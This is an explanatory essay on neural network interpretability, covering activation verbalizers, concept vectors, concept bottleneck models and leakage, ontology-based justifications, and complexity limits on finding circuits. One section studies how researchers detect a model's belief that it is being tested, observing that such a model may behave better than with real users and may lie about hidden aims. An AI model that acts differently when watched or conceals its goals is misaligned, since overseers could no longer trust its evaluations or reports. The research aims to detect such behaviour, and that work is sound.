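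A third approach is to have the verbalizer reproduce only the text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild the input from an activation, and had a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' records, earlier verbalizers invented a patient's name 87% to 99% of the time, while the new method did so 10% of the time. But it gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly replaced invented names with no name. That is still an improvement for a doctor, who is safer with a missing name than with a wrong one. However, the method is deliberately limited to text inversion, so it can't show her what the model did with the summary.

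None of these methods rewards a true account of the model's inner state. Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judging model to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, including claims about inner states. An NLA could therefore become very accurate about texts while its claims about what the model believes or intends stay as unreliable as before.

### Why hidden beliefs are the hardest to check

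An engineer can check some claims without relying on the verbalizer. She can check a claim about the text by reading the text, and a claim about what the model will write next by letting it continue. If a description traces a behavior to faulty training data, as with the Russian replies, she can search the data.

Claims about why a model gave an answer take more work to check, but a researcher can often test them by changing the input. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question in a way that suggested it was correct. If the model answered correctly once they removed the mark, they knew the mark had misled it. They then tested whether an NLA's description could reveal which mistakes the mark had caused. Performance on this test improved early in training and then stopped improving. They also cite an experiment in which several methods that read activations, including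 NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behavior. This is disappointing, because an accurate account of what a state does ought to help with such predictions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind.

When a description attributes a belief to a model, there may be nothing to check it against. The most important example is the belief that it is being tested, since a model that thinks so may behave better than it would with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe this belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it. They compared tests with real conversations, pushed the model's activations toward or away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test questions to sound like requests from ordinary users. Signs of awareness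 in the NLA's descriptions generally changed as expected. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 tests the model never mentioned being tested. They also appeared in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests.

These results are good evidence that some state in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only detected artificial wording or a standard exam format would have responded in the same way. More experiments of this kind may not settle the matter, because the model's only evidence that it is in a test is how the conversation looks. Rewriting a test to look more natural should weaken both a belief that it is a test and the mere recognition of a format.

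If a model believes it is being tested, and doesn't just recognize the format of a test, the belief should affect its behavior. The model might, for example, take more care to follow rules in tasks that have nothing else in common. Researchers could suppress the internal state described as this belief in many such tasks. If the extra care disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence of a belief than the description alone. Asking the model is less useful, since a model that hides its aims may also lie about its beliefs. Researchers can plant a secret or a motive in a test model and see whether a verbalizer finds it, but they can't check descriptions of an ordinary model this way because they have no record of what it believes or wants.

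## What makes an explanation conceptual and what makes it deep

Even a true description of a network's internal state may fail to explain its output. Suppose a network labels a photograph "boat", and researchers correctly report that one of its states responds to masts. A reader still doesn't know whether the network used that state, or why a mast should count toward "boat". A conceptual explanation would be "the picture shows a mast, and masts belong to boats". For it to explain the label, four conditions must hold:

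- The reader has the concept of a mast.
- The network has a state that tracks masts.
- That state contributed to the output.
- The concepts are related so that "boat" follows and the other possible labels don't.

An explanation that mentions a mast is only a quasi-explanation for a reader who doesn't know what a mast is, though a sailor would understand it. If no state in the network tracks masts, the concept comes from the person reading the explanation, as it does when people interpret heatmaps, and the network might also label a row of lampposts "boat". A network can also have a state that tracks masts but never affects the label, in which case switching that state off would leave the score for "boat" unchanged.

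The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Imagine a network that chooses between two labels with these scores:

boat = 2 × mast + blue background

airplane = 2 × wings + blue background

If a photograph has a mast, a blue background and no wings, "boat" scores 3 and "airplane" scores 1. The blue background satisfies the other three conditions, since everyone has the concept, the network represents it, and it added 1 to the score for "boat". But it also added 1 to the score for "airplane", so unlike the mast, it can't explain why the network chose "boat" over "airplane".

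A relation between concepts may hold in the network without being causal in the world. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Swelling doesn't cause arthritis but often accompanies it, so the model can use swelling to make good predictions. "The knee is swollen" could then fully explain the model's grade without explaining why the patient has arthritis.

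### Five meanings of "deep"

A conceptual explanation isn't automatically a deep one, partly because people use "deep" in at least five ways:

- **Many layers.** This is the "deep" in "deep learning". Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that networks with many layers don't thereby have deep explanations.
- **Mechanistic detail.** Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats depth and completeness together as one aim of explanation. A complete explanation covers the whole mechanism, but one that reveals only some of its parts can also be deep.
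- **Domain concepts.** This is the sense in the 2020 survey, where a deep explanation tells a radiologist in medical terms why the output follows.
- **Many what-if questions.** The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward argued in 2003 that an explanation is deeper if it correctly tells us what would have happened under a wider range of changes.
- **Nothing irrelevant.** Michael Strevens, in the 2008 book *Depth*, holds that a good explanation leaves out whatever made no difference to the outcome.

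These can conflict. Suppose a network rates a picture from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows a mast and how clearly it shows water, and answers "boat" when

2 × mast + water > 1.

One picture gets 0.9 for the mast and 0.4 for the water, so its total is 2.2. A mechanistically complete explanation would list every operation that produced those two ratings. Strevens would leave out nearly all of them. He would also leave out the water, because the mast alone contributes 1.8, and the mast's exact rating, because anything above 0.5 would have been enough. His explanation would be that the picture clearly shows a mast.

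By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, leaving out the water makes the explanation shallower. If fog had reduced the mast's rating to 0.4, the water would have decided the answer, since the total would be 1.2 with the water and 0.8 without it, and it has to be above 1. Only the full formula covers that case. The conflict is milder if we ask why the total was 2.2 instead of why the label was "boat", because the water did make a difference to the total.

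An explanation can meet either standard without using domain concepts. If an engineer replaced "mast" and "water" in the formula with "neuron 212" and "neuron 87", she could still use it to answer the same what-if questions, but it would mean nothing to a sailor. The number of layers doesn't matter either, since a network with three layers or 300 could compute this formula.

Zerilli thinks people often need much less than a complete explanation. We usually justify our own decisions by citing beliefs and aims, not events in the brain, and we predict a chess computer's moves by assuming it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli argues that in many cases this kind of explanation is enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided it also lets people track the system's behavior. This is plausible when the explanation cites the system's real reasons, but an explanation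 can track behavior and still cite the wrong ones. A decision tree might have done this for the medical school program that inferred ethnicity from surnames. Someone judging whether that program was fair would need to know that it used surnames.

For an output such as "boat", the most useful measure of an explanation's depth is probably the range of what-if questions it can answer, because researchers can check its answers by changing the picture or the network. The 2020 survey's requirement ensures that the reader can understand those answers.

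### Testing a network for a chosen concept

Concept activation vectors let people test a finished network for a concept of their own choosing. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced them. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a researcher would

1. collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and record the network's activations for both sets at one layer,
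2. train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and take the vector v that points straight across its boundary toward the striped side,
3. calculate, for each zebra picture x, how fast the score for "zebra" would rise if the activation moved slightly in the direction of v, and
4. count the zebra pictures for which it would rise.

The quantity in step 3 is the sensitivity, S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. The final result is

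TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

Suppose activations had only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8). A picture with the gradient (1, −0.5) would have a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and would count, while one with the gradient (0.5, −1) would have a sensitivity of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and would not. If 80 of 100 zebra pictures counted, the result would be 0.8. Only the sign matters, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one.

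Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept unless its results differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a spurious finding that dots were important for recognizing zebras.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions they could check. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were right, and trained a network on each version. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones had relied on the words. The TCAV results closely matched the results of this test. When 50 people looked at heatmaps for two of these networks, they correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

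A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated level 1 cases as level 2. TCAV indicated that a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 was raising the network's scores for level 1. The doctor who reviewed this said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. She could suggest this because the explanation used a sign she already knew how to look for.

One weakness of this method is that a concept may not correspond to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine a network that puts tigers, zebras, lions and cows in four clusters at the corners of a square. If tigers and zebras are at opposite corners, no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. They instead draw a flexible boundary around the concept's region and count how many of a class's examples fall inside it. For bird species, these scores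 correlated at 0.86 with how often the birds actually had each feature, compared with 0.52 for concept vectors.

But this comparison favors a method that detects which features a species has. A network might represent a crow's black wings but ignore them when it names the species, and the region score would still be high. Crabbé and van der Schaar also studied a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, and could read the standard cancer grades from its activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But two of its inputs determine the grade, so it may only have passed that information along.

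Concept vectors also depend on which pictures are chosen as examples *without* the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that this rather arbitrary choice can strongly affect the result.

The most serious recent criticism comes from Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin cancer classifier on pictures without the outline of a microscope lens, so it couldn't have learned to rely on that artifact. They then tested it on pictures in which the artifact often appeared with melanoma. Concept vectors still gave the artifact substantial importance. So did simpler classifiers that only check whether activations reveal a concept, and their scores rose as the artifact and melanoma coincided more often. In such pictures, a network that separates melanoma from other conditions will also separate pictures with a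 lens outline from those without.

Rane and colleagues' alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains once the diagnosis and the other concepts are taken into account. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artifact. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains, so users can see that their list may be missing a concept. On simulated pictures with known answers, ICON's error in two inner layers was 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of the seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. ICON is clearly more accurate, but its error is still too large for anyone to rely on it alone.

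Their experiment also shows why representing a concept and using it are separate conditions. The classifier's early layers represented the lens simply because it was in the pictures, and later layers filtered it out.

### Models that must go through the concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, developers can build them in. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. One predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input, and the other predicts the output from those concepts alone:

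output = f(g(x)),

where x is the input, g produces the concept scores and f turns them into an answer. Koh and colleagues built such a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten features that radiologists already assess, such as bone spurs and the space between the bones. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that score, and the grade changes accordingly.

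The best bottleneck models for grading knees had an average error of 0.418 on the grading scale, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. For identifying 200 species of birds, using 112 concepts such as wing color, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting mistaken concepts improved the models' accuracy substantially. The main drawback is that people have to label the concepts in the training data.

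The design seems to guarantee that the model has a state for each concept and uses it. But g is an ordinary network, so the radiologist can't see how it recognized a bone spur. In the knee model, f is also a small neural network, so she can't simply read the relation between a concept and the grade, though she can change the concept and see what happens to the grade.

Concept scores can also carry information unrelated to their names. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". The model should then have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

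The model could do this because its concept scores were probabilities. A score of 0.05 and a score of 0.001 both mean "almost certainly not a 4", but they also indicate how much the digit resembles a 4. If 9s tended to get the higher score and 0s the lower one, f could use the difference to tell odd digits from even ones. Researchers call this leakage. Similarly, a bone spur score of 0.3 might convey something about the knee other than whether it has a bone spur.

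Leakage can even make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, the model had to decide whether at least two of three quantities were positive, but had concepts for only two of them. The true yes-or-no values of those two determine the answer only when they agree, so a model using only those values could score at most 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999 because its two concept scores also contained information about the third quantity. A person reading those scores would not have known that a third quantity was involved.

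An obvious remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the second stage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that such models can't leak, by definition, if the concepts are also learned independently of the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a lot of information about the digits. Both can be right, because rounding removes the extra information in a probability, but a long enough list of answers can still identify a picture even if none of the questions relates to the task.

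In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested recent models that take their concepts from language models instead of human labels. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or with terms from Roman law, and the models still classified more than 85% of pictures from 100 categories correctly.

The reason is that both stages in these models only multiply by stored numbers and add. If z is the network's summary of a picture, the first stage computes Az and the second computes B(Az), which is the same as (BA)z, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. Calling the intermediate results concepts doesn't change this. With enough concepts, the two stages can do anything that a single stage could do without them. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes a proof that random concepts very probably preserve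 the separation between classes once the number of concepts is roughly proportional to the length of z.

Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the first stage, so the stages no longer collapse into one and accuracy depends on the choice of concepts. This does not prevent leakage in general, since Mahinpei and colleagues' digit model leaked even though it had nonlinear steps.

By 2026, researchers disagreed about whether leakage is always bad. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognize reptiles without a concept of scales, for example, will do badly unless the missing information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga would allow leakage if the model still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and proposes training it to be accurate when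 all the concepts have their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

That may be good advice for building an accurate model that people can correct, but it doesn't fix the explanation. If a model labels an animal "reptile" because of its scales but reports only "four legs" and "long tail", the reader gets the wrong reason. Reporting how much of the score came from unnamed features would be more useful to the reader.

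Leakage is also hard to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one showed almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) uses a test that is harder to pass by accident. The researchers retrain each model after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures, so that the labels no longer match the pictures. If accuracy stays high, the model must be getting its information from elsewhere. Their new design showed no sign of leakage, but a model that takes its concepts from a language model leaked strongly.

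### Deriving an output from an ontology

Unlike concept vectors and most bottleneck models, an ontology specifies how concepts are related. It is a formal list of a field's concepts and the rules that connect them, such as "a train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train". In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) used an ontology to justify the outputs of networks that sort simple drawings of trains into types.

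They trained a small classifier for each concept to read it from the network's activations. A logic program then looked for the smallest set of detected concepts and rules that implied the network's output. For one drawing that a network had assigned to type B, the classifiers detected a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The resulting justification was:

1. The train is long.
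2. It is a freight train.
3. A train that is both is a long freight train.
4. Every long freight train is of type B.

This comes closer to "it has a mast, and masts belong to boats" than a heatmap or a concept vector does, because the conclusion follows from the concepts. For the three networks tested, all the justifications found for a drawing were correct in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of cases. A justification counted as correct if the drawing had the listed features, whether or not the network used them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite say that the justifications are plausible accounts and not necessarily how the networks reached their outputs.

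Some evidence suggests that the networks represent the concepts. Concepts relevant to a network's task were usually easier to read from its activations than irrelevant ones. However, "long train" was also readable from a network for which length was irrelevant, because most of the trains it had to recognize happened to be long. The same kind of coincidence produced the misleading concept-vector result about the microscope lens. A better test would be to suppress the state for "freight train" and see whether the network stops outputting "type B".

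### Concepts supplied by another black box

Labeling thousands of pictures for every concept takes a lot of work, so *Cutting the Black Box* (Atienza, Bresson and colleagues, 2024) gets its concepts from CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a phrase, and training makes the lists similar when the phrase fits the picture. CLIP can therefore score a picture for "trailer" or "beak shape" without new labels.

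Their method explains an image classifier, the teacher, by training a readable student:

1. Choose a dictionary of concepts, leaving out the names of the classes.
2. Have CLIP score each picture for every concept.
3. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs from these scores.
4. At the same time, train a pair of translators to predict the teacher's internal state from the student's intermediate values, and the reverse.

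The student combines concepts with weighted sums, minimums and maximums. If a picture scores 0.2 for "trailer" and 0.7 for "truck cab", the minimum is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.7. The minimum is high only when both concepts are present, while the maximum is high when either is, so the student can represent "both" and "either". For one teacher, delivery branding, truck cab, trailer and heavy-duty tires together accounted for about 75% of the class "truck". The class "deer" depended mostly on "grazing", so the researchers doubted that the teacher would recognize a deer on a beach. To its credit, the method shows that about 60% of the class "cat" came from concepts too minor to list.

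These explanations are conceptual in form, but it is less clear whether they describe the teacher. On pictures from ten classes, the student was right 91% of the time and the teacher 89%, so they disagreed on at least 2% of the pictures and possibly as many as 20%. The student gets its information about each picture from CLIP, not from the teacher, so it could recognize a truck by its trailer even if the teacher never did. Verbalizers have a similar problem when they answer from their own knowledge. Step 4 is meant to prevent this, but successfully predicting one model's states from another's shows only that the states contain related information, not that both models use it in the same way.

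The results also depend heavily on the dictionary. When common English words replaced the concepts chosen for the classes, accuracy fell from 91% to 37%, and "cute" became a leading reason for recognizing cats. The researchers attribute this to biases in CLIP's training data. Even the better dictionary contained odd entries. It explained cats partly by "domestic cat breeds", which is nearly circular, and ships partly by "starboard", the right-hand side of a ship, which would be hard to identify in a small photograph. CLIP has probably just learned to associate the word "starboard" with ships.

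With more classes, the student fell far behind. One teacher was right about 78% of pictures from 100 classes and its student about 27%.

Researchers can measure how well CLIP recognizes trailers, so the fact that it is a black box isn't the main problem here. But CLIP's accuracy doesn't show whether the teacher relies on trailers. To find that out, researchers would have to edit trailers out of pictures and run the teacher again. If the teacher's score for "truck" fell as the student's formula predicts, the explanation would deserve much more trust, regardless of where its concepts came from.

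### Can people use the explanation?

All of these methods assume that people will understand an explanation if it uses familiar words. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a way to test this assumption on people. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong standard if it also states what it has learned in symbols. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the data.

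Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned this into a measurement in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). The comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S, written C(S, P), is the group's mean accuracy at classifying new cases after studying P briefly, without looking at it again. If three people get 90%, 80% and 70% of the new cases right, C(S, P) is 80%. The researchers also record how long people study the program, since harder programs take longer to understand.

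In one set of experiments, people studied short logic programs, some of which used an intermediate concept with a meaningless name. How well people understood a program depended on these names as well as on its complexity. In a second set, people failed to learn a rule about relations between things from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly when given the rule that a learning program called Metagol had found from examples. Some rules are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated, so people may be able to learn such rules from machines.

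Passing this test isn't enough to make an explanation deep in the 2020 survey's sense. A doctor could get a perfect score with the rule about three blood values without knowing why the rule works.

Passing this test also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Muggleton and colleagues tested programs that were the models, so people who understood the program understood the model. With a neural network, the explanation and the model are separate, so people's answers have to be compared with the network's outputs rather than the true labels. Even then, ordinary cases may not reveal a false explanation. People told that the older horse classifier recognized horses by their shape would probably predict its answers fairly well on ordinary photographs, because it usually got horses right, but they would fail to predict its answer for the sports car with the copyright tag pasted onto it.

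Failing the test doesn't always count against an explanation either. "This picture was labeled 'boat' because of the mast" may be a true and useful explanation of one output, even if people still can't use it to predict how the network will label a canoe.

A better test would ask people to study an explanation and then predict what the network will do if someone erases the mast, hides the water in fog, or adds a mast to a picture of a car. Researchers would make those changes and run the network to check the predictions. People would do well only if they understood the explanation and it was right about what the network responds to.

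## Whether every black-box explanation can be made deep

In 2020, Kovalerchuk and colleagues left open whether every black-box explanation can become a deep one, which would say in the reader's own terms why the output follows. People can mean at least four things by this question:

- Does every network have an exact equivalent that anyone can inspect, such as a list of rules?
- Does it have one that is short enough to read?
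- Can anyone find that short equivalent in a reasonable time?
- Can people understand it?

A radiologist who asks why the network flagged one scan needs less than this, because the explanation doesn't have to cover the whole network. But she faces the same obstacles, which are easier to see when explaining the whole network.

### Nineteen trillion rules

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. Once we know which units output zero, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, because the remaining units only multiply and add.

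Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and three units:

p = max(0, x)

q = max(0, y)

r = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = p + q − 2r

If x is 0.3 and y is 0.4, only p and q are on, and the output is x + y, or 0.7. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.6, all three are on, and the output is x + y − 2(x + y − 1) = 2 − x − y, or 0.6. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the three lines divide the plane into seven regions. The network is therefore exactly equivalent to seven rules, such as "if x and y are both above zero and add up to less than 1, the output is x + y".

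For one layer of n units and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. With three units and two inputs, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. With 100 units and 10 inputs, it gives about 1.9 × 10¹³, or 19 trillion. Someone who read one rule per second would need more than 600,000 years. A particular network may have far fewer regions than this, and extra layers can create more, but the number is always finite.

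Language models also contain operations that are not of this on-or-off kind, so the formula doesn't apply to them. But they accept only a limited amount of text at a time, so a table listing the output for every possible input would also be an exact equivalent. An open equivalent therefore always exists in principle.

This doesn't help the radiologist. She wouldn't have to read all the rules, since software could pick out the one that covers her patient's X-ray, as Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggested for their staircases. But that rule is a weighted sum of every pixel in the image, and its weights are the gradient, so drawing them as a picture produces a plain gradient heatmap. The exact equivalent therefore gives her the same kind of explanation she was dissatisfied with, in terms of pixels rather than medical findings.

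### Why most functions have no short description

Many functions have no short equivalent at all, and we can prove this by counting. Consider every function that takes ten bits (zeros or ones) and answers yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and each can get either answer, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Now write each description as a string of bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁹ strings shorter than 1,000 bits, which adds up to just under 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Each string describes at most one function, so the share of functions with a description that short is less than

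2¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 / 2²⁴,

or about one in 17 million. A complete table of a function's answers takes only 1,024 bits. Nearly every function therefore has no description even 3% shorter than its own table.

This holds for any language, including English, decision trees and drawings. A new language can change which functions are easy to describe, but it can't increase the number that are.

Accepting descriptions that are only 90% right doesn't help much. Each one would cover every function that differs from it on at most 102 of the 1,024 inputs, and there are fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ of those. Descriptions under 500 bits, about half the length of the table, would then cover fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ functions between them, which is still less than one in 17 trillion of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions.

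But the argument treats all functions alike, and training doesn't pick a function at random. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines structure as compressibility. A long list of a pendulum's positions has structure because one equation and a starting position can reproduce it. Training data come from a world full of such regularities, and networks can learn them. If a function's answers are random, we can't use 1,000 of them to predict the other 24. So when a network does well on patients it has never seen, it must have learned some regularity, and its behavior has a description much shorter than a table.

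An explanation can be much shorter than a table of inputs and outputs and still be far too long to read. If each pixel of a 512 by 512 X-ray has 256 possible brightness levels, there are 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵² possible images, and no computer could store a table listing a network's output for each one. A network with 50 million weights fits in about 100 megabytes. It is a far shorter description of its own behavior than the table would be, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but not generally easier to understand. Trained networks may therefore escape the counting argument and still have no explanation that fits on a page.

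### A network with no reason for its answers

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones, so that a photograph of a ship might be labeled "frog". The networks learned to give every training picture its assigned label. They had only memorized the labels, so they did no better than chance on new pictures.

Suppose someone asks why such a network called a picture of a ship a frog. It did so because the picture had that label during training. Nothing in the picture justifies the label, so no explainer, however good, can supply the missing concept. One of the collections they used has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, so specifying one labeling takes about 166,000 bits. By the same counting argument, almost none of these labelings has a much shorter description.

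So if "every" means every network that anyone could train, the answer to the survey's question is no. The explanation "it memorized the label" is true and easy to understand, and it correctly implies that the network would have output "truck" if the label had been "truck". I think it is right as an account of the network's history, but it isn't deep in the survey's sense, because it gives no reason in terms of ships or frogs.

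Nobody would use this network, but useful networks also memorize some things. A language model that gives a stranger's telephone number can't have worked it out from other facts. The best explanation of its answer may be that the number was in its training data, and it would be a mistake to keep looking for a deeper one.

Even when an explanation can't be made deep, explainers may produce one that sounds deeper. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for those that succeed by chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that heatmaps, sparse features and even causal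 analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives. If a network seems to recognize frogs, one obvious alternative is that it has memorized the pictures, and new photographs of frogs would settle whether it has.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

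The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, is more optimistic that explanations exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. A trained network makes so few errors on its training data that the same performance from a random network would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC therefore expects something in the trained network's structure to explain its success.

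The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are chains of simple logical operations that turn a string of bits into another string of the same length, and never turn two different strings into the same one. The conjecture concerns circuits on strings of 3n bits with the peculiar property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

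With n = 10, the strings have 30 bits, and 2²⁰ of them, about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit's outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit gives none, it almost certainly has some structure that explains why. For example, a circuit that flips every bit gives none because it turns the final zeros into ones.

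According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of text, and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short text makes the program accept it.
- For 99% of random circuits, no text makes the program accept them.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the program's running time and the text's length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The text is meant to explain the property by pointing out the structure that makes it unsurprising. If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a problem of a very broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows the program to accept some circuits that don't have the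 property.

The version posted on the Alignment Forum, *A computational no coincidence principle*, adds that ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hadn't worked on it directly for a while, and that belief in the conjecture partly supports ARC's whole research program. In March 2025, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proved that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This might make the conjecture easier to refute, because under that assumption, disproving a stronger version also disproves the original. It isn't evidence that the conjecture is true. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

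The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since given more attention to a related idea, the matching sampling principle. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the principle has produced many concrete problems to work on. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents it as a conjecture that if we can estimate a quantity by random sampling, we can estimate it at least as well from the network's structure. For example, suppose a ReLU unit's weighted sum follows a standard bell curve. We could run the unit a million times and average its outputs, but we can also calculate that the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. ARC has been working on this for simple networks with random weights.

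None of this would give the radiologist what she wants, even if ARC is right. ARC says it isn't looking for explanations people can understand, because it doesn't think it is safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. It wants explanations that a program can use, for instance to notice when a network gives a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. These explanations could also be very long. ARC's bolder guess is that they need be only slightly longer than the circuit, which for a network with 50 million weights would still mean tens of millions of symbols. For the network with random labels, the explanation could be the list of labels.

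The conjecture is also about one property of one kind of circuit, so extending it to neural networks relies on analogy. But it usefully separates whether an explanation exists from whether it means anything to us, which people often confuse. There may be an explanation for everything a network does, even if none of these explanations means anything to us.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

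Even if a network contains a small group of neurons that accounts for one of its answers, finding that group by testing every possible one is impractical, even in a tiny network. A hundred neurons form about 10³⁰ groups, and a computer that tested a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer method could avoid this. They call a group of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. They proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input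 is probably harder still. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallower or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

Some easier problems can be solved quickly, such as finding a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without. An engineer can switch off neurons one at a time, leaving each one off, until the output changes. In a network of 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 steps. The last neuron switched off is essential to the circuit that remained just before that step, but many of the circuit's other neurons may be unnecessary.

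Suppose the engineer goes further and removes, one at a time, every neuron whose removal doesn't change the answer. She can still miss the smallest circuit. Say a network answers "boat" when a total is at least 3. One strong neuron adds 3 to the total, and three weak neurons add 1 each. If she removes the strong neuron first, the weak ones still add up to 3, so the answer doesn't change. She can't then remove any of the weak neurons, so she reports a circuit of three. If she starts with the weak neurons, she can remove them all and report a circuit of one. The two circuits have no neurons in common, and each is sufficient. The network used all four neurons, so neither circuit is a complete account of what it did.

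A widely used program for finding circuits also removes components one by one. Adolfi and colleagues think it mostly solves the easier problems, which would explain why its results are sometimes interesting but vary so much between tasks. They also suggest why some circuits match a network on the test examples but fail on other inputs. Fast methods can find a circuit that matches the network on a few known inputs, but matching it on every possible input is a harder problem that these methods can't solve.

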